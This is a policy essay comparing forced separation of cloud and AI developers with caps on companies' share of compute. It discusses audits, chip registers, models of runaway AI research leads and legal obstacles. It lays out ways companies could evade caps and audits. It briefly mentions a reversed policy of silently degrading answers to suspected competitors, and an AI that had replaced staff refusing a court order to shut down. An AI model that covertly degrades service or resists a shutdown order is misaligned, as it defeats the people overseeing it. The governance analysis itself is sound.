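A cap on a company's share of all compute would cover inference as well as training, but it wouldn't distinguish between compute that serves customers and compute the company keeps for its own purposes. Suppose two companies each use 100,000 H100-equivalents, and one uses 80,000 of them to serve customers while the other uses only 20,000. At 15 AI workers per chip, the first company has the equivalent of 300,000 workers for its own purposes and the second has 1.2 million.

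The cap could even make a company more secretive. Suppose a company uses 50 units of compute for customers and 50 for itself, and the cap forces it down to 80. If it values its research more than its sales, it will cut its service to customers to 30 units and keep all of its private labour. Anthropic may have this preference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic treats self-improving AI as its core business plan and warns that it will lose to competitors without it.

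A rule against concentrated power would therefore work better if it limited the compute a company uses for itself and let the company serve as many customers as it can. The AI Futures Project's plan to reserve most of each company's compute for outside customers is close to this. The plan is meant to slow research, but it would also give other people more AI labour. Anthropic, for example, would have to more than double the share of its compute that goes to customers.

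The two aims conflict in several places, however. Someone who wants to slow AI down mainly needs the compute to go anywhere except research. Someone who wants to spread power also has to ask who receives it:

- **One favoured customer.** A company could meet the requirement by selling everything to a single government or business partner. A deconcentration rule would need a limit on each customer's share, and would have to count customers the company controls as part of the company.
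- **The newest models.** The company could sell access to an old model and keep its best one for itself, as OpenAI did while it worked on Navier–Stokes.
- **Ability to pay.** Ord notes that OpenAI charged ten times as much for the version of its model that used the most inference compute. Rich customers would get more labour, and better labour, than poor ones.
- **Dangerous abilities.** Wider access to a model that can help build weapons spreads that power to more people, including some who would misuse it.

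Another of the AI Futures Project's options would partly address the problem of unreleased models by letting companies do AI research only with models that had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. The public would then probably get a new model before the company's researchers could use it. But the rule would not stop a company from using its newest model for other purposes, such as hacking, lobbying or planning.

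Reserving compute for customers also leaves the company with AI labour it could take for itself in a crisis. It could switch the chips that serve customers to its own work within hours, because nobody has to move or rebuild them. A company that used only 5% of its compute for itself could increase its own AI labour twentyfold by cutting everyone else off. A strict limit on internal use therefore needs a second, looser limit on total compute, so that even a company that broke the first would face rivals with substantial compute.

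### How auditors might check

Regulators would first need a way to tell whom the work is for. An Anthropic engineer who uses Claude Code, the company's coding agent, may use the same servers as a paying customer, but the work benefits Anthropic. Internal use would have to include use by the company's staff and affiliates, by contractors who send it the results, and by agents that run without a human user. A business that uses Claude to write its own software would be an outside customer.

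Auditors could then compare a company's chips with its sales. If the company claimed that 700,000 H100-equivalents were serving customers, those chips should produce about 28 trillion tokens a day at GPT-5's rate. If it had billed customers for only 14 trillion, the auditors should ask what the other half of the chips were doing.

The company might have an innocent explanation, since larger models produce fewer tokens per chip and chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI assumed that chips running GPT-5 achieved between 5% and 30% of their peak speed, and a company could hide a lot of internal work within a range that wide. Auditors would need records of which jobs ran on which chips, and would have to check how much compute each model actually needed.

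The AI Futures Project thinks employee interviews, whistleblower protections and harsh penalties might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute. It would still prefer auditors who work inside the company, and suggests AI could help them, because an auditor could wipe the AI's memory after it had read confidential material. Devices that monitor a data centre's network traffic could provide a further check. A crude version might expose customers' conversations, but technical safeguards could reduce that risk.

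Cloud companies could help by checking who their customers are, as banks do. Ansari warns that this is harder for inference than for training. A large training job has one identifiable customer who rents many chips for a long time, while an inference service receives huge numbers of small requests, many from other programs. Ansari reviews 20 methods of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, and finds that for 15 of them, some of the necessary technology is already in commercial use. But that assessment assumes the company running the model cooperates, and a regulator could not count on that if the company wanted to hide a private workforce.

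Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how compute is divided. But the company's published compute figures cover only July 13–20, and a company that chose its own reporting week could schedule internal projects around it. A legal limit would need continuous records or surprise inspections.

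Even when auditors have access, the public may not be able to judge their findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. The same arrangement could work for a legal limit if auditors could show a regulator the full evidence in confidence, but outsiders would have to trust both the auditors and the regulator.

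### What separation does to rented labour

Separating cloud companies from model developers still lets developers rent compute, so it does not limit how many AI workers they can run. At Epoch AI's median rate, the 280,000 H100-equivalents that Anthropic rents at Colossus 1 could run about 4 million GPT-5 workers, with a low estimate of 230,000. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site, according to Epoch AI. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, well above Forlini's figure.

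A split might even make more chips available to the richest developers. If Google had to give up either its cloud or Gemini, Google Cloud would no longer have to reserve chips for Google's own researchers and could rent them to OpenAI or Anthropic. Smaller developers could bid for the same chips, but Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting one had already risen by about 30% in 2026, probably because of demand from those two companies.

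Separation would limit the cloud companies. Under Ramzanali's draft bill, an independent Amazon Web Services could not legally use its chips to run AI as a private research workforce, however many chips it owned, but a laboratory that leased those same chips could.

The laboratory would still depend on a cloud company for its chips, and that company could in principle cut it off if it began to abuse its power. But an independent cloud company would have little commercial reason to do so while the laboratory kept paying, and it might not know what the laboratory's AI agents were working on. Long leases would weaken the cloud company's position further. Under Anthropic's plan to lease whole data centres for its own use, the landlord would control the building and the power supply, but Anthropic would decide what its AI workers did.

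## Which tool better stops one actor from pulling decisively ahead?

A share cap that counts rented chips does more than separation to stop one company from pulling decisively ahead. Separation removes a supplier's motive to hold back its competitors, but the strongest developer can still use as much compute as it can pay for. Neither tool stops a lead that comes from better algorithms. Once AI does most AI research, such a lead could keep growing even if every company had the same number of chips.

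A company could get that far ahead in at least four ways. It could cut competitors off from chips it owns, rent far more chips than anyone else, discover a much better algorithm, or join forces with other companies. The imaginary world with 100 units of compute shows how the tools differ. Firm A owns 40 units, uses 20 for its own models and rents out the rest. Firm B owns 35 and rents out all of them. Firm C has the best model and rents 45 from others. Everyone else together owns 25 units and uses 35.

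### Cutting off a competitor

Suppose C rents 20 of its units from A and 25 from B. If A ended the contract and used those 20 units itself, A would have 40 units and C would have 25. A would go from having less than half as much compute as C to having 60% more, without buying a chip. C could not easily replace the lost units, because all the other chips are in use.

Separation works well here because A's cloud and its models would have different owners. The model business could still outbid C for the chips, but it would have to pay the market price.

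A 30% cap on use would stop A at 30 units, which limits what A can gain. It would not protect C, because A could still end the contract and rent the other 10 units to smaller companies.

Both tools fail when a supplier and its customer compete in the same layer. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen its answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. A company that made only models would have had the same motive, and a cap on its share of compute would not have removed it.

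Neither tool would make a developer share its best models. *Parker Whitfill's quick takes* suggests that developers might even ration outside use if their AI researchers need the compute.

### Renting an outsized fleet

Firm C could pull ahead without owning any chips, and only a cap on use would restrain it. A 30% cap would require C to give up 15 units. If small companies rented all 15, C would have 1.5 times as much compute as A, down from 2.25 times. If A rented 10 of them, A and C would have equal compute.

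This may become the most important of the four cases, because Dylan Patel forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI, both companies like C, will be using most of the world's compute in 2028.

### A better algorithm

Suppose Firm D, one of the small companies, has only 5 units but finds a way to make each one do the work of 10. Its compute can then do as much as 50 ordinary units, more than C's 45. D owns no cloud business and is far below any likely cap, so neither tool affects it.

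A cap would matter when D tried to expand. Without one, investors might help D rent 60 units, equivalent to 600 ordinary units. A 30% cap would limit D to the equivalent of 300, halving its eventual advantage but still leaving it far ahead of everyone else.

Such leads have usually faded within months because competitors copy good ideas, but neither tool requires D to share its method. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models laboratories that use their own AI for research and exchange little with one another. Their capabilities gradually diverge as each builds on its own improvements. The parameters are illustrative, so the model shows how this could happen but not how likely it is.

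How fast secrets leak would matter a great deal. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* concludes that the leading country in AI could eventually produce more than 99% of global output, but only if it tried hard to. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader objected that leaks and spying happen at human speed. If the leader were making progress at 100 times the normal pace, a secret that took six months to leak would be 50 years out of date by ordinary standards.

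### Several companies acting as one

Under a 30% cap, three developers could each hold 30% of the world's compute. If they shared every discovery and followed a common plan, they would together control 90% of it.

Separation would break up some alliances between cloud providers and developers, because it bans the shareholdings and shared directors that tie them together, but three developers could still cooperate with one another. A share cap would help only if the law counted partners as a single holder, as the FCC's spectrum cap did when one carrier had a large stake in another. An informal agreement involves no shareholdings, so competition authorities would have to pursue it as a cartel.

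An alliance can also be more powerful than its total compute suggests. In another scenario in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, none of three developers can sustain accelerating progress alone, but each one's improvements speed up the others' research.

### How far ahead more compute can put a company

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how much a cap could limit a lead. Let *A* be the level of a company's AI and *C* its compute. The level rises at the rate

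d*A*/d*t* = *A*^*p* × *C*^*q*

The exponent *q* measures how much extra compute speeds up progress. If *q* is 0.5, a company needs four times as much compute to double its pace. The exponent *p* measures how much past progress helps further progress. If *p* is below 1, each further 1% improvement is harder than the last.

Suppose one company has *R* times as much compute as another, and both fleets grow at the same steady rate. Solving the equation shows that *A*^(1−*p*) grows in proportion to the running total of *C*^*q*, apart from a starting value that matters less and less. That total is *R*^*q* times as large for the bigger company, so the ratio of their AI levels settles at

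*R*^(*q*/(1−*p*))

If the larger company has twice the compute and *q* = 0.5, it ends up 1.41 times as advanced when *p* = 0 and 1.59 times as advanced when *p* = 0.25. A cap that limits *R* therefore limits the lead.

The lead is larger once AI does the research. If AI at twice the level does twice as much research per chip, *A* × *C* replaces *C* in the equation, and the exponent becomes *q*/(1−*p*−*q*). The same 2:1 compute advantage then gives a lead of 2 when *p* is 0 and 4 when *p* is 0.25.

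| Leader's compute compared with a rival's | People do the research, *p* = 0 | People do the research, *p* = 0.25 | AI does the research, *p* = 0 | AI does the research, *p* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (C and A after a 30% cap on use, if small companies get the spare chips) | 1.22 | 1.31 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 times | 1.41 | 1.59 | 2 | 4 |
| 2.25 times (C and A with no cap) | 1.5 | 1.72 | 2.25 | 5.06 |
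| 20 times (a company at a 20% cap and a rival with 1%) | 4.5 | 7.4 | 20 | 400 |

Capping C cuts its eventual lead over A by more than half in the last column, but only from 1.72 to 1.31 when people do the research. A company that obeys a 20% cap could still end up 400 times as advanced as its nearest rival, as the bottom row shows. The cap works best when several companies are close to the limit.

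### When equal compute is not enough

The formula stops working when *p* + *q* reaches 1, as an example shows. If two companies have the same, constant amount of compute and one is a month behind, it reaches every level exactly a month after the leader, however long the race lasts. But the amount the leader can achieve in a month changes.

If *p* + *q* is below 1, progress slows in percentage terms, so a month's lead gives a smaller and smaller percentage advantage. At exactly 1, a month's lead always gives the same percentage advantage, though any difference in compute would make the gap grow without limit. Above 1, each month brings a bigger percentage improvement than the last, so the gap grows even at equal compute.

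The table tracks a company whose AI is twice as advanced as a rival's because of a better algorithm. Both companies have equal compute, and AI does the research.

| *p* + *q* | Lead at the start | Lead when the rival has improved 10-fold | Lead when the rival has improved 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 3.2 | 7.1 |

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", according to which any gap could only grow once AI's own abilities set the pace of AI research. In this model, that is true at equal compute only if *p* + *q* is above 1, so automating research is not enough by itself.

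A share cap could help even then, if the leader's rivals combined their compute. Under a 20% cap, they would together have four times as much compute as the leader. In the model, with *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.5, that would let them match the percentage growth of a leader whose AI was up to 32 times as advanced as theirs.

There are two problems with this. The model assumes that enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, doubts this, because no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The second problem is that the rivals would have to form the kind of alliance that a strict rule on joint action would forbid. Lawmakers could allow it once one company was clearly ahead, but regulators would have to notice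 the lead in time.

### What the estimates suggest

Researchers usually estimate *p* and *q* together, as the return to research, *r* = *q*/(1−*p*), which is the number of times AI efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, so is *p* + *q*.

The worked examples have returns of 0.5 and 0.67, lower than all the central estimates Tadepalli collects, which range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. At 0.83, a company with twice its rival's compute would eventually be about 30 times as advanced once AI did the research. Above 1, its lead would grow without limit. Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), assumes about 1.25.

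Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, based on comparing growth in AI efficiency of about 2.5-fold a year with growth in research staff of about 2.4-fold. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the data are consistent with either a lead that fades or one that grows explosively. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, the source of the language-model estimate, also reports estimates that range from below 1 to above it, and calls the underlying measures very imperfect.

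In Tadepalli's model, self-sustaining progress depends both on efficiency and on how quickly AI takes over new research tasks. If AI takes them over too slowly, the tasks that still need people will slow down everything else. Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli does not treat that figure as a probability.

AI probably has not reached this point yet. To reach it, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points. That is a compounded gain of 9% a point, and the engineers probably overestimated it. But the paper predicts that the effect will grow as models improve.

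Even a runaway lead might be temporary or narrow. AI could speed up the parts of research where results are easy to check, but progress could then stall because other parts had not kept up. AI could also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at the planning or persuasion that would help someone seize power.

The usefulness of a cap also depends on whether automated researchers can make progress without running more experiments. Whitfill and Wu model this question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If extra thinking can replace experiments, better AI speeds up research even when the number of chips is fixed. If it can't, thousands of automated researchers may have to wait for the same chips. Compute would then limit the speed of research, the lead would stay closer to the columns for human research, and a cap would remain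 effective. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* finds the evidence on this question inconclusive.

### Where each tool works best

The case for a share cap is strongest when a lead grows through reinvestment. A company with better AI earns more, buys more chips and improves its AI again. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models this process for two competing economic blocs. It simulates 20 years under thousands of combinations of assumptions and identifies the runs in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's.

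Sytsma then reruns them with restrictions that begin when the leader's income is five times the follower's. The restrictions slow the leader's investment in hardware, its technical progress and its learning from using AI. When the lead came from reinvestment and learning, the strongest version prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of cases. When better AI directly sped up further AI progress, the strongest version prevented the gap in only 12% of cases and delayed it by an average of little more than a year in the rest.

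Compute limits alone would presumably achieve less than the whole package, and companies may not behave like blocs. Still, when the strongest restrictions began earlier, they prevented about 25% of the explosive cases instead of 12%. A cap should therefore be in force before anyone has a large lead. It would also be easier to pass then, because few companies would have to give up chips.

Separation is most useful while developers still depend on their competitors for compute, as Anthropic does. A cap can guarantee that other companies have chips, but not that a particular developer will get any. Separation also keeps the developer's hardware under a second company's control. If a developer defied a court, the court could order the cloud company to switch off the machines. A developer with its own data centres would have to carry out the order itself, and its staff, or the AI that had replaced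 them, might refuse.

The cap is still the better choice for preventing a decisive lead. Separation keeps developers competing but does nothing to stop one of them from getting far ahead of the others.

### Would a cap make companies race?

By limiting the leader's advantage, a cap could produce several evenly matched companies that all cut corners on safety. A company that is a year ahead has time to test a dangerous model for months, but it may feel that it doesn't if a rival is only three weeks behind.

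At historical growth rates, a cap that reduced the leader's advantage in compute from 10:1 to 2:1 would shorten its lead from about ten months to three. The leader would lose about seven months that it could have spent on safety.

A leader doesn't have to spend the time that way, though, and could use those months to build an even more powerful model. It has a strong reason to do so if it believes that small leads will soon become permanent. A cap at least removes one way to race, since a company at the limit can't get ahead by outspending the others on chips.

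The cap doesn't remove the incentive to automate research first, so the objection still has force when *r* is above 1. The best answer is to combine the cap with safety rules for every large developer, such as compulsory testing before they use a model internally. Each company could then take the time to test without falling behind competitors that skipped it. Companies of similar size may also accept such rules more readily than one that is far behind and hopes to catch up by taking risks.

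### Would fewer projects be easier to oversee?

A government can guard one laboratory more closely than ten, and with fewer laboratories, there are fewer places where a terrorist could steal a dangerous model. Developing leading AI also has very high fixed costs, while serving one more customer costs little. Forethought compares AI development to a natural monopoly, an industry that one company can supply more cheaply than several.

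A single project with far stronger AI would be difficult to oversee, because it might be the only organisation able to check the systems it supplied to the army. With several comparable projects, a government could ask one to examine another's work and buy military AI from more than one supplier. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless they need to do so to reduce other risks.

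Konwinski argues that AI safety, like safety in medicine and aviation, depends on many researchers being able to find mistakes, and proposes a shared research organisation with enough compute to work on the most advanced AI. This organisation could use some of the compute that a cap frees up, although Konwinski accepts that its budget would not match those of the largest companies.

The argument for fewer projects is still a good reason not to set the cap too low. A 20% cap requires only five holders, few enough for a government to inspect each one closely, while a 2% cap would require 50. Equal shares alone would not make five companies safe. Forethought sees a serious risk that an executive or official could use one of several similar projects to seize power.

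### A cap within each layer

Separation alone could leave one enormous cloud company or one enormous developer. After A split, B could buy A's former cloud and own 75 of the 100 units, unless competition authorities blocked the deal. B could not build models with them, but it could decide which developers were able to grow. Meanwhile, C could keep renting more chips every year.

One answer is to combine the two tools. Splitting the industry by layer would keep cloud companies separate from developers, one cap would limit the share of compute each cloud company owns, and another would limit the share each developer uses.

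| | No new rule | Separation only | 30% cap on use only | Separation and 30% caps in both layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units owned by A's cloud | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Units owned by B | 35 | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| Units used by C | 45 | 45 | 30 | 30 |
| Most that A's cloud could use for its own models by ending its customers' contracts | 40 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

With both tools in place, a cloud company that turned against C would control at most 30 units, and C could look for chips among the other 70. A secret deal between a cloud company and a developer would also achieve little, because the developer could still use only 30 units. But the tools would not stop three developers from working together, or one of them from finding a much better algorithm.

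It would also be the most disruptive option. Integrated companies would lose the savings from designing chips, data centres and models together, and regulators would have to measure two shares instead of one. A lighter version would let developers own data centres for their own use, as Ramzanali's draft bill does, and count those chips towards the cap on use. Only companies that rented chips to other developers would have to stay out of the model business.

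The cap is essential to this lighter version. Without it, Firm A could obey the separation rule by closing its cloud business and keeping all 40 units for its own models. The rule would then cause the shortage it was supposed to prevent. With a 30% cap on use, A would have to sell at least 10 units or rent them to companies that don't develop AI.

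## Which tool is easier to enforce?

Separation is easier to enforce once it has happened, because ownership changes slowly and companies disclose much of it. A share cap requires a running count of chips. But a regulator with such a count could act within months, while a break-up can take years in court. Officials in the United States and the European Union would need a new law to apply either tool to the whole AI industry.

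### Ordering and policing a split

A separation law has to define the layers, and companies would test the limits of every definition. Ramzanali's draft bill lets a cloud company use AI if the sole purpose is to improve its own operations. A program that moves computing jobs between data centres to save electricity would qualify, but the company would probably break the law if it sold the same program to customers.

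Officials then have to decide what belongs to each business. The Justice Department faced this problem when it asked a court to make Google sell AdX, an exchange where websites auction advertising space. Its proposed order covered contracts, customer records, past bidding data and anything else "reasonably necessary" to run the exchange. A trustee would have settled disputes about what was necessary, subject to the plaintiffs' approval. Separating Google Cloud from Gemini would probably cause more of these disputes, because the same chips and engineers may serve both.

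The seller also needs a buyer, and Leonie Brinkema, the judge in the advertising case, doubted that AdX had a credible one. Microsoft was an obvious candidate, but Digiday reported that a purchase by Microsoft would have needed its own antitrust review. Few companies could afford AWS, so Amazon might have to distribute AWS shares to its own shareholders, which would leave the problem of common owners.

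After the sale, a regulator mainly has to check shareholdings, directors, staff and large contracts. Companies could report most of this once a year. The Justice Department argued that conduct rules without a split would give the court and the plaintiffs the "ongoing role of ad tech bureaucrats". That is a good argument for separation, but Ramzanali's bill also includes non-discrimination duties, which would need the same continual supervision.

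### From a chip register to a penalty

Enforcing a share cap starts with a register, like the one in *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement between the United States and China. Chip factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips would all have to register with the government and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. The blogger Scott Alexander defends this register in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compares it to American rules for addictive medicines, which cover every step from factory to pharmacy, and guesses that it would raise chip prices by a few percent.

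US rules on certain chip exports have required some of these checks since January 2026. Companies must verify their customers' identities, much as banks do, and have an independent laboratory test the chips' performance. A domestic cap would extend similar checks to sales within the United States.

The regulator would then assign each chip to the company that can use it, estimate the world total, and publish the assignments and the total. It should treat the published total as final for that quarter, even if better data arrive later. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that an error in its figures for Oracle had inflated its world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. In an official total, the same error would let a company at a 25% cap hold about 250,000 H100-equivalents too many. The regulator could correct the next total, but punishing a company for relying on the last one would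 be unfair.

The mildest response to a breach is to stop the company from adding chips until growth elsewhere brings its share back down. For a larger breach, the regulator could make the company end some of its rental contracts or sell chips. An order to switch chips off would be weaker, because the company could switch them on again in a crisis.

### What regulators can check, and how soon

Sales records are ready to use, since a few companies design most AI chips and know their direct customers. But *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a study by the think tank IAPS, says that checks on buyers cannot follow a chip after the sale. The register would need updates whenever a chip changed owners or moved to another site.

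Governments can also look for data centres without the owner's help. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists satellite images that show buildings and their heat, records of electricity use, customs data and tips from employees. Governments can roughly estimate how many chips a data centre has from its power capacity. The Colossus 1 data centre has about 300 megawatts, according to the investment site Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Epoch AI used a rate of 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt for Anthropic, which would give Colossus 1 about 260,000, close to the actual figure of about 280,000.

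Such estimates can miss a change of chips inside the same building, and they cannot show who uses the chips. Public information is also incomplete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 systems, but only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

Cloud companies can help with enforcement. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, independent scientists describe a system in which developers notify a government or international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company confirms the notification before providing the chips. The board considers this technically feasible and suggests starting with large training runs to spare smaller developers. A share cap would need broader records because it also covers inference and experiments.

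Inspectors could start work at once if they had access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how they would count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none were removed. They could check a random sample of racks instead of counting every chip each time. If 5% of the racks listed in the register were missing, inspectors who checked 100 at random would find at least one missing more than 99% of the time.

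Automatic meters are less ready. The UN board describes sealed devices that record a chip's power use and its communication with other chips, and reveal any tampering. Data-centre owners could add them to existing hardware, but the devices cannot show what a chip is computing. More advanced checks built into the chips would take a few years to develop and install widely. Experts disagree about whether such checks could work between rival governments. The most optimistic think that two years and tens of millions of dollars would be enough to begin production at scale, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

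*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is more hopeful. It concludes that governments cannot yet verify each other's compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. One scheme would put monitoring hardware in data centres and send confidential records to a separate facility that both sides had inspected. The report assumes difficult conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms, secret military uses of AI, and developers who can train one model across many sites with little loss of efficiency.

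To enforce a cap on companies, the regulator needs to know how many chips a company can use, but usually not what the chips are computing. A government can also demand records from companies on its own territory and send inspectors to them, which it cannot do to a foreign rival. If the law limited only the compute that a company used for itself, auditors would need harder technology to tell internal work from customers' work.

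### Finding the chips that already exist

A new register would miss chips sold before it began, but the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips (Alexander, *Introducing Plan A*, Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Most are in huge data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, so they are hard to hide. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

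The estimate assumes that both governments control the companies that make new chips and want the agreement to work enough to let each other's auditors in. It allows for cheating, but assumes that the United States enforces the policy competently and that a secret Chinese effort to divert chips begins a year before the agreement. Nobody has tried such a search on this scale. The technology for monitoring the data centres where the chips would end up is still one to two years away, by the plan's estimate.

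If investigators missed 1.5% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 300,000 would remain hidden. That could matter a great deal under a treaty that bans dangerous training, since that many chips can train a very large model. It matters much less under a share cap, because if a company at a 25% limit secretly had all the missing chips, its true share would be about 26%.

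A government acting alone would not have China's cooperation, but it could inspect domestic data centres and obtain sales records from American chip designers. The larger problem for a domestic cap is therefore deciding who controls each chip.

### Ways around a cap

A company could get around a compute cap by creating a friendly research institute, paying it to rent chips and receiving the results. Those chips would not count towards the company's share if the law attributed them only to whoever signed the rental contract. Counting the holdings of partly owned companies, as the FCC's spectrum cap did, would not be enough, because the company need not own any part of the institute. The cap would also have to count chips that others use on the company's behalf.

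In a joint venture, the law could divide the chips between the partners or count all of them for each partner. Suppose two developers each own half of a venture with 1 million H100-equivalents. Dividing the chips would add 500,000 to each developer's total, even if one partner could use the whole site for months at a time. Counting the full million for both is a safer way to prevent a decisive lead, but it would discourage companies from sharing a data centre fairly. A contract that reserved chips for each partner would allow a more accurate count.

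A company could use short rentals to exceed a compute cap between reports. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX for compute at the two Colossus sites runs until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026). The capacity ramped up over two months. The January 2025 export rule required reports every February and August. If a cap used the same timetable, a company could rent a huge data centre just after the February report, give notice in April and leave before the August report.

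The law could use a company's average over the whole period instead. A company that used 1 million H100-equivalents for nine months and 2 million for three would average 1.25 million. But three months with twice the compute might give it a large lead, so the law would need to limit the peak as well as the average.

Companies could also rent chips abroad, which the UN board identifies as a way around checks based on a chip's location. Offshore sites are hard to audit from sales records alone. Epoch AI describes a Bloomberg investigation suggesting that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported from Nvidia. A US law could count a company's compute use worldwide and require foreign buyers of American chips to report large customers. The export rule of November 2026 already counts compute by user for customers based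 in China and other arms-embargoed countries.

Spreading a training run over several sites can get around a ceiling that applies to a single site, but not a cap on a company's total, because the regulator adds up the chips at every site. Harack and colleagues assume that splitting runs this way will become easy, but Alexander reports that the largest successful "decentralised" training run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model. The method may improve, which would make a register that covered only giant data centres less reliable.

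### Ways around a split

Separated companies can rebuild much of their old relationship through contracts and investments. Google and Anthropic are already separate companies, but Google owns about 14% of Anthropic, and a contract limits the stake to 15%, according to Fortune (2026). In April 2026, Google agreed to invest up to $40 billion more, with $10 billion due immediately. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie the other $30 billion to revenue targets.

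Anthropic has in turn promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion for computing capacity, whether or not it uses all of it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). If Anthropic spent the first $10 billion of Google's investment on Google's chips, Google would in effect have invested compute instead of money.

A separated Google Cloud could make a similar deal. A 15% stake is below the threshold for control in Ramzanali's draft bill, so a regulator would have to decide whether a revenue target counts as influence over strategy. The company could argue that any investor would want such a target. Lawmakers could avoid this argument by banning cloud companies from owning any shares in AI developers, but developers would lose a large source of funding.

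Loans are another way to gain influence. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with chips, is financing Anthropic's chip rent through $42 billion of notes, with 9% interest that compounds rather than being paid in cash. A lender on that scale may have a lot of influence without owning any shares. An exclusive supply contract could also tie a developer to one cloud company or leave the developer's competitors without chips. Regulators would therefore have to examine the largest contracts as well as shareholdings.

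### Who has the legal power

American courts can break up a company after finding that it illegally gained or kept a monopoly, but being large is not illegal. Splitting every integrated AI company would require an act of Congress. A share cap would too, because export controls do not cover an American company's purchases at home. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to make companies report large computing clusters. The order did not limit the clusters' size, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

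The European Commission can order a company that has broken EU competition law to sell a business, but only if no conduct rule would work equally well or if any equally effective rule would burden the company more than the sale would. The Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law on large platforms that can also cover cloud services, allows a forced sale after systematic breaches. The EU would need new legislation to separate the whole AI industry, like the legislation it passed for electricity in 2009.

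The EU has no power to impose a share cap either, since the compute threshold in its AI Act only triggers extra duties. A European cap could make compliance a condition of selling AI in Europe, but European officials could not inspect a data centre in Memphis without American consent.

### Years in court

The US government sued Google over its advertising business in January 2023. PPC Land (2026) reports that Judge Brinkema rejected the proposed sale of AdX, Google's ad exchange, on September 2, 2026. At the 3.3-fold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates, the world's AI compute would have increased about 70-fold during the case.

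According to Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, Brinkema thought a break-up would be too complex and that conduct rules could do the same job. Brinkema was also unwilling to disrupt a market that AI might soon change. Google must let competing exchanges connect to its system for publishers on the same terms as AdX, and a court-appointed monitor will help oversee the rules for six years, although the plaintiffs had asked for 15. Montoya objects that Google has repeatedly replaced one unfair practice with another and has broken similar orders abroad.

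A sale would have taken longer still, because a court would almost certainly have suspended the order during an appeal. AdExchanger reports that Brinkema suggested conduct rules would be quicker for this reason. Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google’s ad tech empire* (2025) estimates that a full appeal could take 18 to 30 months. The world's AI compute would grow 6-fold to 20-fold in that time. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, American agencies have now failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

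A separation law would avoid part of this delay, because the government would not have to prove that each company had an illegal monopoly. Companies could still sue over the law's meaning, as the coal railways did. Ramzanali's bill gives companies 12 months to comply, which is optimistic for businesses as large as AWS.

Companies would challenge a cap in court too, and the court might suspend it during the lawsuit. But if the regulator won, it could bring a company back under the limit fairly quickly. If a company reached 40% of the world's compute during the lawsuit and then had to stop growing, its share would fall to 25% in about seven months if the world's compute kept growing at its current rate. That might still be too late if the company had already used the extra compute to gain a decisive lead.

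### The tools side by side

The table compares an industry-wide separation law with a cap on the share of compute each company can use.

| Criterion | Separation | Share cap |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed | Shareholders, directors, loans and large contracts | Chips by type, site and user, plus a world total |
| Frequency of checking | Yearly, and before large deals | Monthly or continuous |
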